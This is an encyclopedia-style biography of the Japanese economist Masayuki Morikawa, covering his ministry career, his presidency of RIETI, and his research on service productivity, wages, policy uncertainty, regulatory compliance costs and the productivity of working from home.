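# Masayuki Morikawa: Japanese economic official, RIETI president and economist

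## Morikawa's career in the ministry, universities and research institutes

Masayuki Morikawa (森川正之) is a Japanese economist and former government official who studies productivity, the labour market and economic uncertainty. He is a Distinguished Senior Fellow at the Research Institute of Economy, Trade and Industry (RIETI), a policy research body with close ties to Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI). He also heads the Economic Research Institute of the Japan Society for the Promotion of Machine Industry (JSPMI). He was RIETI's president from April 2020 to March 2024, and Eiichi Tomiura has held the post since. Before RIETI, he spent 27 years as a career ministry official, including several years on postings to universities and research institutes, and he was publishing economic research well before he left. His most recent work includes surveys of how Japanese workers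 use artificial intelligence.

### From MITI to METI, 1982–2009

Morikawa took a degree in interdisciplinary social science at the University of Tokyo in March 1982. A month later he joined the Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI), as METI was called until 2001. The start and end months of his posts come from his Hitotsubashi University staff profile, *Morikawa Masayuki*. According to the profile, he spent his first twelve years in the Minister's Secretariat, the bureau for machinery and information industries, the Industrial Policy Bureau and other offices.

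Morikawa took his first research post in May 1994, at MITI's own research institute. Ryutaro Komiya, an economist who had directed the institute, described its central mission as the academic analysis of the policy issues facing the ministry, in a 1997 text that RIETI (2024) quoted in a newsletter. In a 1995 book about the rise of the yen, Morikawa and Komiya wrote about what determines exchange rates. Morikawa's Japanese-language CV (Morikawa, 2025) also lists two papers of his own from the institute's review, one from 1997 on the machine industry and the growth of Japan's prefectures, and one from 1998 on how parent companies and their subsidiaries diversify.

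From June 1995 he was an associate professor at Saitama University's Graduate School of Policy Studies and also held a research title at the MITI institute. He moved to the National Graduate Institute for Policy Studies in 1997 and stayed until June 1998. He taught industrial policy at both universities and at the University of Tokyo.

He then returned to the ministry as director of the research office in its Small and Medium Enterprise Agency, where he edited the official publication *Small Business in Japan 1999*. After a year there, he became economic counsellor at the Japanese embassy in Australia. He held that post until July 2002, and MITI became METI during his time abroad.

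Morikawa's three directorships at METI were all in units with a broader remit than a single field such as trade or energy. From 2002 to 2003 he ran the Policy Planning Office in the Minister's Secretariat, which coordinates the rest of the ministry. He then moved to the Economic and Industrial Policy Bureau, which handles questions that cut across industries. There he directed the Macroeconomic Affairs Division (in Japanese, the "research division") from 2003 to 2005, which follows growth and the business cycle. From 2005 to 2007 he directed the Industrial Structure Policy Division, which deals with the mix of industries and how it changes, including the long shift from manufacturing to services that later became one of his main research subjects.

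Morikawa did academic research while he was still a ministry official. *Curriculum Vitae* (Morikawa, 2026) lists a 2004 article in the refereed journal *Small Business Economics* on information technology and the performance of small and medium-sized Japanese firms. He was its only author, and he was running the Macroeconomic Affairs Division at the time. Kyoto University awarded him a doctorate in economics in March 2007, four months before he left the Industrial Structure Policy Division.

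He spent the following year as a researcher at a productivity centre, the JPC-SED, and as a senior fellow at RIETI. In September 2008 he returned to METI as Deputy Director-General in the Minister's Secretariat, his last ministry post. He stayed on at RIETI as a consulting fellow, a part-time position for people, many of them officials, whose main job is elsewhere. In July 2009 he became RIETI's vice president.

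### RIETI and the president's job

RIETI opened on 1 April 2001 under its own statute, Act No. 200 of 1999. It is an incorporated administrative agency, a public body that does government work from outside the ministries. Its staff are not civil servants, and it has more freedom over hiring and budgets than a ministry division would. RIETI attributes the choice of this form to the need for an organisation with "a certain degree of independence from the government", where officials, academics and private-sector experts could work together.

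RIETI is only partly independent of METI. Its legal purpose is to contribute to economic and industrial policymaking and to spread knowledge of the economy, and its offices are in METI's annex building. METI also chooses the chairman, and Morikawa served under two. METI (2020) announced the appointment of the economist Makoto Yano for a four-year term, and METI (2023) announced the appointment of the trade economist Shujiro Urata for the remaining fifteen months of that term.

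RIETI has both a chairman (*rijichō*) and a president (*shochō*), titles that are easy to confuse in English. Under its internal rules on organisation and duties, the *独立行政法人経済産業研究所組織及び業務分掌規程* (2001), the chairman directs the business of the whole institute, while the president represents its research and oversees how the institute carries it out and publicises it. Only the chairman, the director and the auditors are legally officers. Both the chairman and the president sit on the management council, which normally meets at least once a month with the chairman presiding. The president is also chief research officer. In fiscal 2019, the last year before Morikawa took over, RIETI ran 65 research projects and published 222 papers, according to its *Annual Report April 2019*.

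Morikawa became president after almost eleven years as vice president, during which he divided his time about equally between management and his own research. His 2014 book on productivity in services, published during that time, won the Nikkei Prize for Excellent Books in Economic Science. He succeeded Yano, who became chairman on the same day.

In an interview that RIETI (2020) published that summer, Morikawa said his role would differ a little from that of earlier presidents, whom he described as world-class economists. He saw himself as a coordinator between fellows and officials, between in-house researchers and university professors, and between researchers and administrative staff. He said his advantage over his predecessors, if he had one, was that he understood to some degree what both officials and researchers were thinking. In his view, people who have only done research rarely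 know what will resonate with officials, and officials do not know how much work goes into writing a paper.

Morikawa saw the essence of evidence-based policymaking, which RIETI had made one of its priorities, as officials meeting researchers often enough to pick up some academic common sense, even in fragments. He said formal evaluations also matter, including those that compare how outcomes changed for people a policy reached and for people it did not. He thought an official with a draft policy should know whom to ask, and might hear that a similar measure had worked in the United States. So he wanted the section heads and deputy directors who think up new policies to become consulting fellows. Such informal contact leaves few records, and it is hard to say how much of it his presidency added. Fukao notes in *Greetings from the RIETI Chairman* that the regular meetings between RIETI's programme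 directors and METI's bureaus began in 2024; Morikawa stepped down that year.

RIETI's four-year objectives, which took effect in the month Morikawa became president, did not mention the coronavirus. He recalled that the 2011 earthquake had struck just before an earlier plan began, and that RIETI had responded with a series of columns and papers on the earthquake's economic effects. He expected similar work on the pandemic and thought it important, as president, to give such research a fair share of resources. In RIETI (2021), he called the crisis "important as material for new research".

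Early in his term, Morikawa co-edited *Economics of the COVID-19 Crisis* (Nikkei Publishing, 2020), which combined analysis with policy recommendations while the crisis was still under way. Near the end of his term, he was sole editor of *The Japanese Economy and Policy Challenges in the Post COVID-19 Era* (University of Tokyo Press, 2024). He also continued his own research, including surveys on working from home.

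Throughout his presidency he also held a post at Hitotsubashi University, first as a professor in its Institute of Economic Research (2020–2023) and then as a specially appointed professor until March 2025. He taught applied microeconomics and contributed to a course on evidence-based policymaking. RIETI introduced Tomiura as president and the economist Kyoji Fukao as chairman in its newsletter of 12 April 2024. Morikawa became a Distinguished Senior Fellow that month.

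### The machine industry institute and the vocabulary of productivity

Morikawa has headed JSPMI's Economic Research Institute since April 2023, overlapping with his last year as RIETI's president. JSPMI is a foundation set up in August 1964, with help from members of the machine industry, to promote their sector. JSPMI's *Economic Research Institute* says the institute studies the industry's economics and management, publishes reports, holds lectures and runs a specialist library. The institute still works with RIETI through Morikawa. In February 2025 they held a joint seminar, advertised in JSPMI's *人工知能・ロボットと生産性・労働市場*, where he was to present results from his own survey of workers on artificial intelligence and robots, comparing the machine industry with other sectors.

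A column he wrote for the institute, *機械工業の生産性と日本経済* ("The productivity of the machine industry and the Japanese economy"), briefly introduces the reasoning behind much of his research. Economists divide the growth of real output into contributions from labour, capital and productivity. Labour input is the number of workers multiplied by their hours, and in Japan it is bound to fall with the working-age population. Adding capital helps only if the investment earns a return, and a country that forces investment ends up with idle plant and bad loans. Higher productivity makes more investment worthwhile, and Morikawa concludes that lasting growth depends on productivity.

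Labour productivity is output, or value added (sales minus the cost of bought-in goods and services), per worker or per hour worked. A hair salon with five staff that produces 30 million yen of value added in a year has a labour productivity of 6 million yen per worker, or 3,000 yen per hour if each works 2,000 hours. Total factor productivity (TFP) is output relative to labour and capital combined, so TFP growth is the part of output growth that increases in labour and capital do not account for. If the salon buys equipment that lets the same staff serve more customers, its labour productivity rises, but its TFP may not, because the extra equipment may account for the whole gain.

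Microdata are records of individual firms, establishments or people, rather than industry or national totals. In a panel survey, researchers question the same respondents again later, so they can follow change within one firm or person instead of comparing two different groups.

### Closeness to the ministry

Morikawa says on his Hitotsubashi faculty page, *MORIKAWA, Masayuki*, that most of his empirical studies use microdata. RIETI is a good place for such work, and he has worked on its projects to build up and use its data since 2013. In one pandemic study, he linked a survey of firms to official firm statistics to see how the firms that took COVID-19 support had performed in the years before the pandemic. University economists can also apply for government microdata, so his advantage was probably familiarity and convenience more than exclusive access. He has also examined official figures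 critically, in a 2019 paper on how corrections to the government's monthly labour survey affect productivity research.

In the 2020 interview, Morikawa also said that he had taken many research ideas from his dealings with officials at METI and elsewhere, and that policy offices are full of original material for research.

The same closeness is a reason for caution. METI picks RIETI's chairman, and RIETI consults policymakers from the time it sets up a research project. Morikawa wrote in 2020 that researchers and officials should share an awareness of the issues while keeping "an appropriate distance". Yano said more bluntly that year that an evaluation can come out positive, negative or zero, and that officials have to understand that some results will be negative.

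Shortly before Morikawa's term as president ended, RIETI (2024) summarised several of his 2023 articles in its English-language magazine, and two of them bear directly on government policy. In the first, on COVID-19 support, he found that firms that used it had lower productivity and wages long before the pandemic, and that those that used several schemes or used support repeatedly tended to do worse still. He warned that such support may keep inherently inefficient firms alive, and more so the longer it lasts. This is a tentative inference, because the finding shows which firms took the support but does not measure its effect on them. It was still inconvenient for the president of METI's research institute to publish, since METI's responsibilities include small firms. In the second article, on compliance costs, he estimated that following rules and regulations takes up more than a fifth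 of all working time in Japan.

He has made similar complaints in the press. In 2012, as vice president, he wrote in a business weekly that unstable politics greatly impedes growth. In September 2023, as president, he wrote a column in the *Nikkei* newspaper on how regulations and rules constrain economic growth, and after he stepped down he wrote there about the harm from fiscal uncertainty. He has also criticised the government's growth strategy.

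He published several of these criticisms while in office, which is stronger evidence of independence than speaking up only after retirement. Most of them, though, concern the budgets, rules and political instability of the government as a whole, and a ministry concerned with growth can tolerate such criticism fairly easily. The work on COVID-19 support is better evidence because it is closer to METI's own business. A list of publications cannot show whether he ever avoided a question because of where he worked.

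## Research on service industries, productivity and wages

Much of Morikawa's research starts from the industrial policy question of whether Japan's services are unproductive and, if so, whether the government can do anything about it. Services, broadly defined, employ about 80% of Japanese workers, and in its 2015 growth strategy the government set a target of 2% annual growth in their labour productivity. Morikawa (2016) objected that there was surprisingly little robust evidence that Japanese services lag behind those of other countries, which was a premise of the usual argument that deregulation would help them catch up. He had already taken this view in *How to Enhance the Productivity of Service Industries* (2008), where he wrote that nobody yet knew whether service productivity was high or low.

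In a 2016 magazine article, Morikawa pointed out that unemployment was just above 3% and firms were short of staff, yet the economy was growing by less than 1% a year. He concluded that Japan was close to the limit of what it could supply, so short-term stimulus would not help much. He argued that faster growth had to come mostly from services, which make up over 70% of the economy.

Productivity in services is hard to measure, partly because customers usually consume a service as the firm produces it. A factory can build up stock in a slow month and sell it later, but a cinema cannot sell Tuesday's empty seats on Saturday, so its measured productivity depends on attendance as well as on how well it is run. Statistics may also miss differences in quality, counting one delivery whether a courier comes back the same evening or leaves the parcel at a depot.

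### Population density and personal services

Morikawa tested this dependence on customers in *Economies of Density and Productivity in Service Industries* (2011), published in the *Review of Economics and Statistics*. He found that productivity in nearly all the personal services he examined was 7% to 15% higher where population density was twice as high.

Morikawa (2008) set out the method in a working paper with the same title. He used METI's survey of individual establishments in ten industries, including cinemas, golf courses, bowling alleys, fitness clubs, wedding halls and beauty salons. For each industry he estimated a production function, an equation that relates output to inputs:

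ln Y = β₀ + β₁ ln L + β₂ ln K + β₃ (main-business share) + β₄ (chain) + β₅ ln (density)

Y is output, L is the number of employees and K is capital. The other terms are the share of the establishment's sales that comes from its main business, whether it belongs to a firm with several establishments, and the population density of its municipality. The survey did not record the value of buildings and equipment, so Morikawa used bowling lanes, tennis courts, theatre seats and salon beds as physical stand-ins for capital. He measured output first as value added and then, where he could, as a physical count such as games bowled or weddings held.

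If β₁ and β₂ add up to more than one, doubling both staff and capital more than doubles output. Their sum averaged about 1.2 across the ten industries and was below one only for culture centres, which run adult classes. Businesses that belonged to a chain were also more productive, by roughly 10% to 15% for golf courses and bowling alleys and by more than 30% for fitness clubs.

The density coefficient, β₅, was mostly between 0.1 and 0.2, compared with 0.03 in manufacturing and 0.05 in retail. The 2008 paper reported this as a gain of 10% to 20% when density doubles, reading the coefficient directly as a percentage. The exact calculation, 2 to the power of 0.1 or 0.2, gives a gain of 7% to 15%, the range in the published article.

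Suppose a cinema with ten staff in a sparsely populated town sells 100,000 tickets a year, or 10,000 per worker. Morikawa's estimate for cinemas, which measures output by the number of visitors, implies that an identical cinema in a town twice as dense would sell about 109,000, or 10,900 per worker. Both cinemas show the same films at the same hours with the same number of equally skilled staff working at the same pace, but the denser town has more customers living nearby, so fewer seats stay empty. A car factory gains much less from having more people nearby because it can ship its cars anywhere.

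Higher prices could have produced the same pattern, since a big-city bowling alley can charge more per game. When output was measured in physical counts, which exclude price differences, the density effect stayed about the same size for cinemas, golf courses, tennis courts and beauty salons. It roughly halved for bowling alleys, driving ranges and culture centres, and was no longer statistically significant for fitness clubs. So higher prices explain part of the advantage in some industries, but seldom all of it.

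The 2008 estimates do not establish that a given cinema would gain 9% by moving to a denser town. They compare different establishments using ordinary least squares, which cannot by itself separate the effect of a place from the kind of firm that chooses it. Good managers and skilled workers may prefer dense cities, and the survey recorded neither skills nor hours.

Morikawa's checks partly answer this objection. The chain variable controls for some differences in management. Adding the number of local rivals changed the density coefficient little in most industries, which suggests that competition and shared know-how are not the main cause. He also tested the economist Chad Syverson's argument, based on American concrete plants, that weak producers cannot survive in dense markets. If so, productivity should vary less among the firms that remain. In denser areas it varied less among golf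 courses, fitness clubs and beauty salons, but more among theatres and wedding halls. Morikawa concluded that productivity in dense cities is higher across the whole range of firms, and not only because the weakest are missing. This is evidence against Syverson's mechanism as a general explanation, but it does not rule out good firms choosing cities, which would also raise the whole range. A better test would follow the same establishments as the population around them changed, though Morikawa could not link the survey's different years.

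Morikawa concluded that mergers, chains and more compact towns might raise service productivity, but would make it harder to maintain regional balance and for existing firms to survive. Japan's population is shrinking, and he calculated that an even decline across the country would reduce service productivity by about 0.1% a year through lower density alone.

### Three books and a price list for growth policy

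The density study became a chapter of *Productivity in Service Industries*, Morikawa's prize-winning 2014 book. In RIETI's *Productivity in the Service Industries*, his introduction to the book, he describes it as analyzing service productivity and its causes with microdata on firms, establishments and workers. The first part examines whether services really are unproductive by comparing how productivity varies and changes among firms. The second part covers the effects of services being produced and consumed at the same time, with chapters on density, energy efficiency and fluctuations in demand.

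In *Toward a Service-Oriented Country* (2016), Morikawa argued for putting services at the centre of growth policy. The misconceptions he describes in *Productivity: Misconceptions and Realities* (2018) include the beliefs that the purpose of higher productivity is to make companies more profitable, and that Japan's productivity is low because fierce competition stops firms from charging high prices. Both beliefs confuse money with output. If every hairdresser doubled their prices, their takings might rise, but they would not give any more haircuts, so productivity adjusted for prices would not increase.

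Between the first two books he tried to put numbers on the policies themselves. Governments rarely say how much growth they expect from each measure, as he complained in *Quantitative Effects of Growth Policies* (2015), so he collected estimates from statistics and existing research. RIETI reproduced the main ones in 2026:

| Change | Added growth per year (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Employment rate of women aged 25–44 rises by 5 points | about 0.08 |
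| Employment rate of people aged 60 and over rises by 5 points | about 0.16 |
| Growth rate of the foreign workforce doubles | about 0.02 |
| Corporate tax rate falls by 10 points | about 0.1–0.2 |
| Research and development spending rises by 1% of GDP | about 0.3–0.4 |
| School achievement reaches the world's top level | about 0.6 |

Education and research have the largest effects, though Morikawa cautioned that they take a long time to work. He also wanted governments to identify what was slowing growth, and in later work he included the cost of complying with rules. He offered the figures as rough benchmarks of what Japan would gain if it achieved each change. It is harder to estimate whether a particular policy would bring the change about, and no known policy reliably moves a country's schools to the top of the world.

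ESRI, the Cabinet Office's research institute, later produced similar estimates for research spending, with an increase of 0.5% of GDP adding about 0.2 percentage points to annual TFP growth. In slides that RIETI published in February 2026, Morikawa put Japan's potential growth at 0.4% a year and saw no improvement from successive growth strategies, although he acknowledged that growth might have been even lower without them.

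### Manufacturers that sell services

Manufacturing and services have also become harder to distinguish. METI expects manufacturers to earn more from activities such as maintenance and digital services, a shift it calls "Manufacturing X". In *Service-oriented Structural Transformation of Manufacturing Firms* (2025), Morikawa used METI's annual survey of firms with at least 50 regular employees to check whether this is happening.

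Among firms with any manufacturing sales, the proportion that also sold something else rose from 35.3% in fiscal 2010 to 43.7% in fiscal 2023. Non-manufacturing sales grew from 11.1% to 13.6% of the total. However, more than half of these sales were wholesaling, often of goods made by the firm's own subsidiaries, which is not really a new line of business. Services in the narrower sense, such as machine repair and professional services, rose only from 1.1% to 1.8%, and would reach 2.7% by 2040 if the trend continued. Individual firms are therefore shifting toward services only slowly, though the survey does not capture services that manufacturers sell through separate subsidiaries.

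Firms that got a larger share of their sales from these narrower services tended to have higher returns on assets and faster sales growth afterwards. Morikawa found no clear link between this share and the level of labour productivity. He did not claim that services caused the better results, since firms choose their own mix of business.

### Why wages lag behind productivity

Morikawa has long argued that Japan cannot keep raising wages without raising productivity. National figures seem to undermine this link. Between 1994 and 2023, real output per hour rose by 1.2% a year (about 41% in total), while real pay per hour rose by 0.8% a year (about 26%).

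Using the same METI survey, however, Morikawa found in *Are Productivity and Wages Decoupling in Japan?* (2025) that individual firms with 10% higher productivity pay about 6% more. The result is similar for levels and five-year growth, and for labour productivity and total factor productivity. More productive firms can afford to pay more, and may need to in order to keep good staff. Better-paid workers may also produce more, so the link probably runs both ways. Morikawa suggests that pay rises proportionally less than productivity because wages fluctuate less than profits.

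Most of the national gap between productivity and wage growth comes from prices. Before adjusting for inflation, output and pay per hour both grew by 0.9% a year. Economists adjust output using the prices of what Japan produces, which fell by 0.3% a year, and pay using the prices of what households buy, which rose by 0.1%. These prices diverged partly because Japan's terms of trade, the price of its exports relative to its imports, worsened by about 40% over thirty years. If workers make 10% more machines but each machine trades for 10% less imported fuel, they produce more but cannot afford more fuel. Falling electronics prices also widened the gap. Real productivity in electronic components grew by 11.5% a year, while real wages there grew by 1.8%.

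Morikawa's second explanation is a changing mix of firms. Suppose a large firm produces 80% of value added and pays 6 million yen per worker, while a small one produces the rest and pays 4 million. If only the small firm raises pay, by 10%, the simple average wage rises by 4%, but the average weighted by value added rises by only 1.4%. Similarly, among Japanese firms present in both fiscal 2010 and 2023, real wages fell by 0.23% a year on a simple average but by 0.71% when larger firms counted for more. Smaller firms had raised pay faster, perhaps because of labour shortages and higher minimum wages. Firms that paid well in 2010 also tended to grow more slowly afterwards.

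Morikawa found that shifts of resources towards more productive firms raised aggregate total factor productivity substantially, while the link between a firm's size and its pay weakened. A policy that speeds up these shifts could therefore raise productivity without raising wages as much.

He also thinks workers may be accepting flexible hours or work from home in place of higher pay. In an August 2024 survey, he asked people who worked from home how much more pay they would need to go in every day. The average answer was about 20%, and the median was 10%. The desire for flexibility is well documented, but its effect on national wages is much less certain. In the 2025 paper, he mentioned this trade-off only as one possible reason for slow wage growth at large firms, but by February 2026 he listed it among three main causes of the national gap.

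At the February seminar, RIETI's director Seiichiro Inoue asked whether the change in working styles was supposed to hold down wages relative to GDP before any price adjustment. Morikawa's figures show no gap between the two on that basis over 1994–2023 as a whole, so flexible work probably explains little unless something else was pushing pay up. The same applies to the changing mix of firms, although that does help explain why the average firm's experience differs from the national total.

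### The Baumol effect

Even rapid progress in one industry may do little for the whole economy in the long run. The Baumol effect, named after the American economist William Baumol, arises because industries compete for the same workers. When higher productivity raises factory wages, care homes have to raise pay too or lose staff. They cannot look after many more residents per worker, so their costs and prices go up. If people still want care, it takes a growing share of their spending.

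If half of all spending goes on goods whose productivity grows by 4% a year, and half on care whose productivity does not grow, overall productivity grows by 2% a year. If care's share of spending rises to 70%, overall growth falls to 1.2%, even though the productivity of goods still grows by 4%.

The industry figures in Morikawa's wage paper fit this account. Between 1994 and 2023, productivity grew by 2.5% a year in Japanese manufacturing, did not grow in health and social work, and fell by 0.7% a year in hotels and restaurants. Wage growth varied far less between industries. Morikawa's slides show that IT manufacturing's share of GDP grew enormously at constant prices but not much at current prices, because its products became so much cheaper. He thinks AI could follow the same pattern, with the work it cannot take over limiting growth in the rest of the economy.

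## Surveys on policy uncertainty, regulation and working from home

Morikawa's research on services and wages relies mostly on official records of what firms have already done. He writes his own questionnaires to learn what those records don't show, such as whether a manager expects taxes to change or how much of the week her staff spend on paperwork. Research companies send the questionnaires to thousands of firms or workers for him.

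### Why uncertainty can delay investment

Suppose a firm can build a plant for 100. The government is about to make a tax decision that will leave the plant worth either 150 or 70, with equal chance. The plant is worth 110 on average, so a firm that builds now can expect to gain 10. A firm that waits will build only if the decision is favourable, so it has an even chance of gaining 50 or nothing, which is 25 on average. Waiting is better unless the delay costs more than 15, for example in lost sales.

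The advantage of waiting, which economists call its option value, grows with uncertainty. If the plant were going to be worth either 130 or 90, its average value would still be 110, but waiting would gain only 15. Waiting has this advantage only because the firm cannot undo the investment. If it could resell the plant for 100, it would risk nothing by building at once. Morikawa applies the same reasoning to hiring regular employees, because dismissing them is costly.

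### Which policies firms find uncertain

Earlier studies generally treated policy uncertainty as a single quantity. In *What Type of Policy Uncertainty Matters for Business?* (2013), Morikawa asked firms about nine separate policies. He sent the questionnaire to all 2,309 companies listed in Tokyo and Osaka, and 294 replied. Half of the respondents found trade policy highly uncertain, when the press was reporting heavily on whether Japan would join the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement. Only 8% found business licensing highly uncertain, although many people saw deregulation as central to Japan's growth.

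The sample was small and included only listed companies. For *How Uncertain Are Economic Policies?* (2016), Morikawa therefore approached 15,000 listed and unlisted firms in late 2015 and received 3,438 replies. He asked how clear the future of each policy was for the firm's medium-term management. Firms could choose "very unclear", "somewhat unclear" or "not very unclear". He used the everyday Japanese word for "unclear" because he thought firms would find it easier to answer than "uncertain". The slides that RIETI published in February 2026 compare the share of firms that chose "very unclear" in 2015 and in a 2023 survey:

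| Policy | 2015 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Government finances | 26.5% | 47.8% |
| Social security | 39.1% | 45.4% |
| Taxes | 21.6% | 35.5% |
| Monetary policy | 15.1% | 32.6% |
| Labour market rules | 17.9% | 27.6% |
| Environmental regulation | 9.8% | 20.6% |
| Regional development | 21.6% | 19.6% |
| Trade policy | 23.3% | 13.5% |
| Business licensing | 7.5% | 7.6% |

The real increase for government finances may have been much smaller than the table suggests if firms in 2023 were thinking of public finances in general. The 2015 question was about government *spending*, according to the Japanese version of that year's study, which RIETI published. A separate 2015 question about the deficit and public debt had a much higher figure, 42.0%.

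Firms may also be very unsure about a policy that hardly affects them. Morikawa asked about this separately in 2015, and only 9.3% of firms said government spending strongly affected their business, compared with 47.6% for taxes. In 2013 he had asked how much uncertainty about each policy affected the firm, but many firms seemed to answer about the policy itself, so he later asked about that instead.

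He also asked firms when the government should make a final decision on raising the consumption tax. An early decision gives firms time to plan, but waiting lets ministers see how the economy is doing, so keeping that flexibility means accepting some policy uncertainty. Some 41% of firms preferred an early decision, 26% preferred a late one, and the rest had no clear preference. Firms also doubted that the government would meet its 2% target for productivity growth in services, giving it a 32.5% chance on average.

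### Surveys and newspaper indexes

The best-known alternative is to count newspaper articles. In *Policy Uncertainty In Japan*, Arbatli, Davis and colleagues (2017) built monthly indexes going back to 1987 from articles that contain terms for the economy, policy and uncertainty. Their main index tends to rise when investors expect larger swings in share prices, exchange rates and interest rates.

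An index like this can show that uncertainty about trade policy rose last month, which an occasional survey cannot. It is much less useful for comparing trade policy with, say, building regulations, because newspapers write more about some subjects than others. Firms in a survey answer the same question about both, but their answers date quickly. In 2023, trade policy worried few Japanese firms, but in *Trump Tariff Policy and the Role of Economics*, Morikawa reported that the newspaper-based index of trade policy uncertainty was rising sharply for Japan and had reached a record for the United States.

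The two methods can also give different results. Nicholas Bloom, one of the economists who developed the newspaper index, said in Aventine's *Newsletter / Issue No. 83* that text-based measures rose sharply in 2025 while measures based on surveys and financial markets did not. He called this the "uncertainty puzzle". Newspapers may have exaggerated the uncertainty, or firms may have been slow to react to it.

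### From doubt to lost investment

In the 2015 survey, 66% of firms named capital investment as one of the two decisions that policy uncertainty affects most, and 56% named hiring regular employees. These answers rank the decisions but do not show how much investment the firms gave up.

Morikawa first tried to measure the effect with the 2013 survey. Firms with more doubts about policy expected slower sales growth over the next three years, by about one percentage point a year for each standard deviation of doubt. This is large compared with the average forecast of 6%. But managers whose firms have poor prospects may also be gloomier about government, and the result measures expected sales rather than investment.

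For *Business Uncertainty and Investment* (2016), Morikawa used the Tankan, the Bank of Japan's quarterly survey of about 11,000 companies. Each company says whether business conditions are favourable, not so favourable or unfavourable, and what it expects next quarter. He compared these forecasts with the same companies' answers three months later. A company that expected favourable conditions and then reported unfavourable ones had an error of minus two. He took greater variation in errors across companies to mean higher uncertainty.

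After allowing for changes in business conditions, a one-standard-deviation rise in this measure went with investment plans that were 2.7 percentage points weaker, about half the average upward revision of 5.6%. Morikawa called this an association and acknowledged that something else might drive both uncertainty and investment. He also had data only for six groups of companies, divided by size and by whether they were manufacturers, rather than for individual companies.

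In a short update published by RIETI in August 2025, Morikawa used data on individual firms from 2004 to 2023. Firms that answered "unsure" when a government survey asked about their own business outlook invested about 4% less one and two quarters later. He compared each firm with itself at other times and controlled for its sales, so the result does not simply reflect a difference between cautious and confident firms. Bad news could still make a firm both unsure and unwilling to invest.

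This is reasonably good evidence that firms invest less when they are unsure about their own business. The evidence that government policy causes this uncertainty is weaker. In the 2016 study, business uncertainty was only weakly correlated with the newspaper index, at about 0.29. Business uncertainty also rose little around the 2014 increase in consumption tax, which firms knew was coming. That fits Morikawa's advice that governments should be predictable, but it is only one event. Two quarters of lower investment also don't show a permanent loss, since a firm that waits may invest later.

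Morikawa's book *Uncertainty and Japan’s Economy* (2025) presents his results alongside Japanese and international research. It has chapters on economic forecasts, households, the labour market and policy.

### Time spent on rules

Morikawa estimated from a 2021 survey of workers that complying with rules takes up about a fifth of working time. He reported the estimate in *Compliance Costs of Regulations and Productivity* (2022), which became a journal article in 2023. This work includes inspections, paperwork and, as he wrote in a column for RIETI, training on data protection and harassment. He calculated that halving the time spent on it would raise Japan's total factor productivity by about 8%.

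He gave more detail on the calculation in a follow-up, *Compliance Costs of Government Rules and Regulations* (2025). In the 2021 survey, compliance took 20.7% of working hours on a simple average, or 23.3% when weighted by pay. Halving the second figure would free almost 12% of the country's labour. Because labour's share of national income is about two-thirds, output would rise by about 8% with no extra workers or capital. Japan's total factor productivity grows by only about 0.5% a year, so the gain would equal more than a decade of productivity growth.

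The calculation assumes that time spent complying with rules produces nothing and that workers would use the freed time as productively as the rest of their day. It also leaves out the benefits of the rules, so it counts an hour spent on a safety inspection as lost even if the inspection prevents an injury. Morikawa accepts that judging such rules on efficiency alone would be wrong. Some compliance work may be pure waste, such as entering the same data on two forms, but his surveys cannot show how much.

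The 2021 question also covered companies' internal rules and voluntary industry rules, which the government cannot simply abolish. In October 2024, Morikawa asked 8,269 workers only about government rules and official guidance. The simple average of time spent on compliance fell to 17.2% of working hours, and the estimated gain from halving that time fell to 6.6%. The narrower question made surprisingly little difference. Perhaps most compliance work comes from government rules, but workers may also find it hard to tell where a rule originated. Among public administration staff who did any compliance work, it took up more than half their hours, perhaps because some of them handle official documents as their job.

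Estimates from other countries are far lower. Morikawa cites research estimating compliance at 1.3% to 3.3% of wages in the United States. The methods differ, and he acknowledges that Japanese workers may have overstated their hours. If the true Japanese figure were 3.3%, halving it would raise productivity by only about 1%. The estimate of 8% therefore depends heavily on how well people judge their own working hours.

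### Growth, debt and social insurance

Morikawa uses these findings in his columns for the *Nikkei* newspaper. In *Issues That Tend to be Overlooked in Growth Strategies* (January 2026), he supported the aim of Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi's government to raise Japan's productive capacity through innovation and skills. But he thought growth strategies often overlook obstacles to growth, such as regulation and public debt. As in 2016, he saw little need for measures to boost demand.

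In *Fiscal Uncertainty Holding Back Income Growth* (December 2024), Morikawa wrote that growth over the previous 20 years had fallen short of government projections by more than one percentage point on average. Such optimistic forecasts make borrowing look safer than it is. Private forecasts had also been too high, by 0.8 points, so he doubted that having an independent body make the forecasts would solve the problem. He suggested basing budgets on forecasts corrected for past errors.

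There are arguments for the spending and tax cuts Morikawa criticises. He acknowledges that low interest rates long allowed Japan to spend more without raising taxes, and that economists disagree about how public debt affects growth. Support can also help households through a difficult period even if it doesn't raise growth. Morikawa accepts that aim, but in *Uncertainty Reduces Effectiveness of Macroeconomic Policies* (2024) he argued for concentrating help on the people worst affected.

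Supporters of an income-tax cut in 2024 also wanted to remove the "1.03 million yen barrier", an income threshold that discourages some part-time workers from working more hours. If the cut worked, it would increase the supply of labour, which Morikawa wants. He objected that it would raise take-home pay only once, while lasting wage growth needs higher productivity.

In the January 2026 column, he supported his warning about debt with a survey in which workers put the chance of a fiscal collapse within ten years at about 20% on average. The survey measures public anxiety more than the actual risk. Morikawa had also interpreted a similar figure differently in the past: when firms in the 2015 survey put the chance of a collapse by 2030 at 24%, he concluded that they did not think it very likely.

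In *Dependence on Social Insurance Revenues Creates Adverse Effects on Economic Growth* (June 2026), he criticised Japan's reliance on social insurance contributions to pay for its ageing population. Revenue from these contributions has risen by 4.3% of GDP since 2000, compared with about 2% for consumption tax and 2% for income and corporation taxes combined. He argued that contributions discourage work and investment much as income and corporation taxes do, and that consumption tax does less damage. The OECD has recommended raising Japan's consumption tax in steps to 18%.

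The main argument against relying on consumption tax is that it is unfair to poorer households. It takes a larger share of their income because they spend more of it, while employees' contributions generally rise with pay. Morikawa would compensate these households with refundable tax credits, which pay money to people who owe little or no tax. Voters also strongly resist a higher consumption tax, and many parties have campaigned to cut or abolish it. Morikawa did not estimate how much growth the change would bring, although he had made such estimates for growth policies in 2015.

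### Rating productivity at home

During the pandemic, Morikawa also used questionnaires to study how productive people were when working from home, which official statistics did not record. He surveyed employees in June 2020 for *Productivity of Working from Home during the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2020), asking those who worked from home to compare their productivity there with that at their usual workplace.

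About 32% of employees had worked from home, and home working made up about 19% of all working hours. Morikawa found that they rated their productivity at home, on average, at 60% to 70% of its usual level. His survey of firms, reported in a 2021 paper with the same main title, gave a similar average of about 68%. The agreement is somewhat reassuring because employees and employers have different reasons to exaggerate, but both surveys relied on impressions and did not measure output.

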